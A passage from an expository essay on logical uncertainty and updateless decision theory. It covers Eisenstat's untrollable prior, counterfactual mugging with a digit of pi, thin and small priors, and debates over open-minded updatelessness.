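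A real troll is unlikely, and Demski worries more that mathematicians might troll themselves. An agent has to choose which proofs to look for. If the search happens to turn up many surprising consequences of one conjecture and few of its negation, the agent may be very confident and wrong when its deadline arrives.

Someone suggested to Demski that the problem comes from ignoring how the theorems were selected. For example, a person who sees only red balls from a ball pit should conclude little about the other colours if a friend is picking out the red ones. Eisenstat's prior, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, makes a version of this correction. Like Demski's earlier prior, it builds a random list of sentences that don't contradict one another. In Eisenstat's version, the sentences are drawn from a fixed distribution $\mu$ and checked only by propositional logic. Eisenstat's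 new idea was to treat the list as the order in which the agent will learn the sentences. When the agent learns its third theorem, it updates on the fact that this sentence came third, which is more specific than the fact that it is true.

The next sentence is then always a fresh draw from $\mu$. If $\phi$ is still open, it could be the next one drawn, so its probability is never below $\mu(\phi)$ and, by the same argument for its negation, never above $1-\mu(\text{not }\phi)$. If $\phi$ and its negation each have weight 0.01, the probability of $\phi$ stays between 0.01 and 0.99 until something settles it. Demski also shows that the agent's beliefs converge, and that the limit depends only on which theorems the agent eventually sees, not on their order.

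A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected that this protection is weak for most sentences. Since the weights add up to 1, at most a hundred sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For a sentence with a weight of one billionth, the bound allows the probability to swing across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The choice of $\mu$ therefore determines which beliefs are safe from manipulation. Because convergence happens only in the limit, the order of the proofs can still determine what the agent does at a deadline.

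### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of π

In the cases so far, the agent keeps acting on an early prior because something went wrong. Some decision theorists would have it do so on purpose. Their standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails.

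Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $0.5\times 10{,}000-0.5\times 100=4{,}950$ dollars. After the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. An agent that updates on the coin therefore refuses to pay, and Omega, which predicts this, gives it nothing if the coin lands heads. An updateless agent pays because it chooses its policy using its prior and keeps to that policy after seeing the coin.

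Omega could use the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π instead of a coin, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails. An updateless agent that initially gave both values a probability of 1/2 pays even after it has computed the digit and knows that it is 1. In general, it pays if its initial probability for 0 was above 1/101. Two agents with the same objective may therefore agree on every digit of π, but one pays and the other refuses because they had different logical priors before they computed anything.

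Updateless agents can still make use of computation. If Ann has time to compute the digit, the policy "compute the digit, then open the door it indicates" is best for her whatever the digit is, so an updateless Ann would adopt it under any prior. Her early prior affects what she does after the computation only if her action when the digit has one value changes the outcome she would get if it had the other.

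Benson-Tilsen explains why an agent might want to be updateless. Before it learns a logical fact, it has to give some weight to worlds in which the fact is false. Afterward, it no longer cares about those worlds. The earlier agent in effect has different goals from the later one, so it has a reason to bind the later one, for example by committing it to pay Omega.

### Thin and small priors

To be updateless about logic, an agent needs a logical prior that it can keep. Benson-Tilsen calls this missing object a "thin" prior, one that the agent could calculate more precisely without taking in new logical facts. A logical inductor doesn't meet this requirement, because its traders keep computing and their results change its prices. The prior must also be informed enough to predict the consequences of different policies, and it must let the agent learn from later computations by choosing policies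 that depend on their results.

These requirements conflict, since predicting what a policy leads to usually takes computation. Some facts may be built into the prior, but then the agent can't make updateless bargains that depend on them. The difficulty may go beyond the choice of probabilities. In the discussion of Demski's post on the complete class theorem, a commenter remarked that Peano arithmetic is already "updateful", because it allows one to learn that a sentence is true. He doubted that one could build updateless reasoning on it and didn't know what could replace it.

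A "small" prior, which Benson-Tilsen tentatively attributes to Paul Christiano, is easier to obtain. The agent computes a finite set of beliefs once and uses them to decide which computations to run next, and the results determine what it does after that. Such an agent is probably stable, but only trivially, because one can say only that it does what seemed best at one early moment. With a thin prior, one could hope to say more about how the agent will behave over time. Benson-Tilsen would still accept a small prior that contained enough knowledge for the agent to learn from later computations, if the designers understood that prior well enough.

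A small prior is the clearest case in which the original prior still determines what an agent does despite further computation. In the example with the bit, an agent whose small prior gave $q=0.1$ wouldn't run the program. If the designers had stopped computing its beliefs a moment later, $q$ might have been 0.2, and the agent would have run it.

### Open-minded updatelessness and its critics

Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, argues that an agent shouldn't keep an early prior forever. If Omega comes back every week and uses the same coin, or the same digit of π, each time, an updateless agent keeps paying $100 a week for the benefit of a world it knows doesn't exist.

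A strange prior can cause worse trouble for an updateless agent. A dogmatic prior has to keep the agent from testing its threat, but an updateless agent can refute a hypothesis by looking around and still act on it. Demski imagines an agent that at first gives a probability of 1/2 to living in "Lizard World", where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega. The agent discovers at once that it lives on Earth, but it still refuses Omega there, because it weighs the lizards' reward by its prior probability. Even a probability of one millionth is enough if the reward is $5 billion and the agent values every dollar equally. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a world with a weight of one millionth can change only close decisions, but a designer could give Lizard World a weight of 99 percent.

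Demski considers a principle he calls Eventual Learning. At time $t$, the agent acts as an updateless agent would with the beliefs it had at some earlier time $f(t)$, where $f(t)$ grows without limit. Suppose in week $t$ it uses its beliefs from week $\sqrt{t}$, and it learned in week 20 how Omega's coin had landed. It keeps paying Omega on that coin through week 399, then refuses. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because its older beliefs don't include the result of the latest toss. Demski doesn't fully endorse the principle. He uses it to show that an updateless agent may fail to learn which decision problem it faces.

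Demski also considers treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain, though he admits that this is only a sketch. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will ask five times about the same coin. Paying every time would leave the agent with nothing after tails. If the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two worlds, as in Nash bargaining, it pays twice and ends up with $20,500 after heads or $300 after tails.

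One objection is that an agent that updates, even slowly, has a reason to make itself updateless. Demski replied that nobody has proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. A commenter objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same trouble with strange priors. In the commenter's example, someone who thinks a god probably rewards people after death for not eating apples will never eat one, and the remedy is a reasonable prior. Demski answered that evidence can at least reduce an ordinary Bayesian's belief in such a god, while for an updateless agent only the prior probability matters. His answer is convincing for Lizard World, which the agent can observe to be false, but less convincing for a god who gives rewards only after death.

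Another critic held that every decision requires a choice between updating, which gains information but loses the benefits of commitment, and not updating, which keeps the agent's commitments along with the errors in its prior. Under Demski's proposals, an agent updates on some facts and not on others, which spreads the choice over many decisions but can't remove it from any of them.

The term "open-minded" comes from *Open-minded updatelessness* by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, which studies agents that fail to think of some possibilities. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new hypothesis, it works out what prior it should have had from the start and follows the policy this prior would have favoured. The paper's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Alice loses 1 if she alone swerves and 10 if they crash. She first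 assumes her opponent predicts her and will swerve if her policy is never to swerve. Then she sees him drive on, and it occurs to her that he may be a "crazy" driver who never swerves. If she now thinks she should have given this a probability above 1/10, she swerves.

An ordinary opponent can exploit Alice's willingness to consider new hypotheses by driving on so that she thinks of the crazy type. Macé and colleagues prove that no agent can always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and also be safe from such exploitation. They prefer to accept the exploitation, because an agent that ignored the new hypothesis would crash into every driver who really was crazy. They leave open how to extend their account to logical uncertainty.

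In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni rejects the argument for updatelessness. An updateless policy earns the most money only according to the prior, and the agent is no longer uncertain in that way when it has to act. He agrees that the earlier agent may have good reason to bind the later one. But if it failed to do so, the later agent has no reason of its own to comply. On his view, an agent that has computed the digit should refuse to pay, whatever its logical prior was, unless it can no longer change its policy.

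According to a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, updateless agents with different priors may fail to coordinate with one another and will probably do worse on average. Suppose two updateless drivers play Chicken, and each starts out more than 90 percent sure that the other will foresee a policy of never swerving and give way. Both adopt that policy. Even if each then works out exactly what the other will do, neither swerves, and both lose 10.
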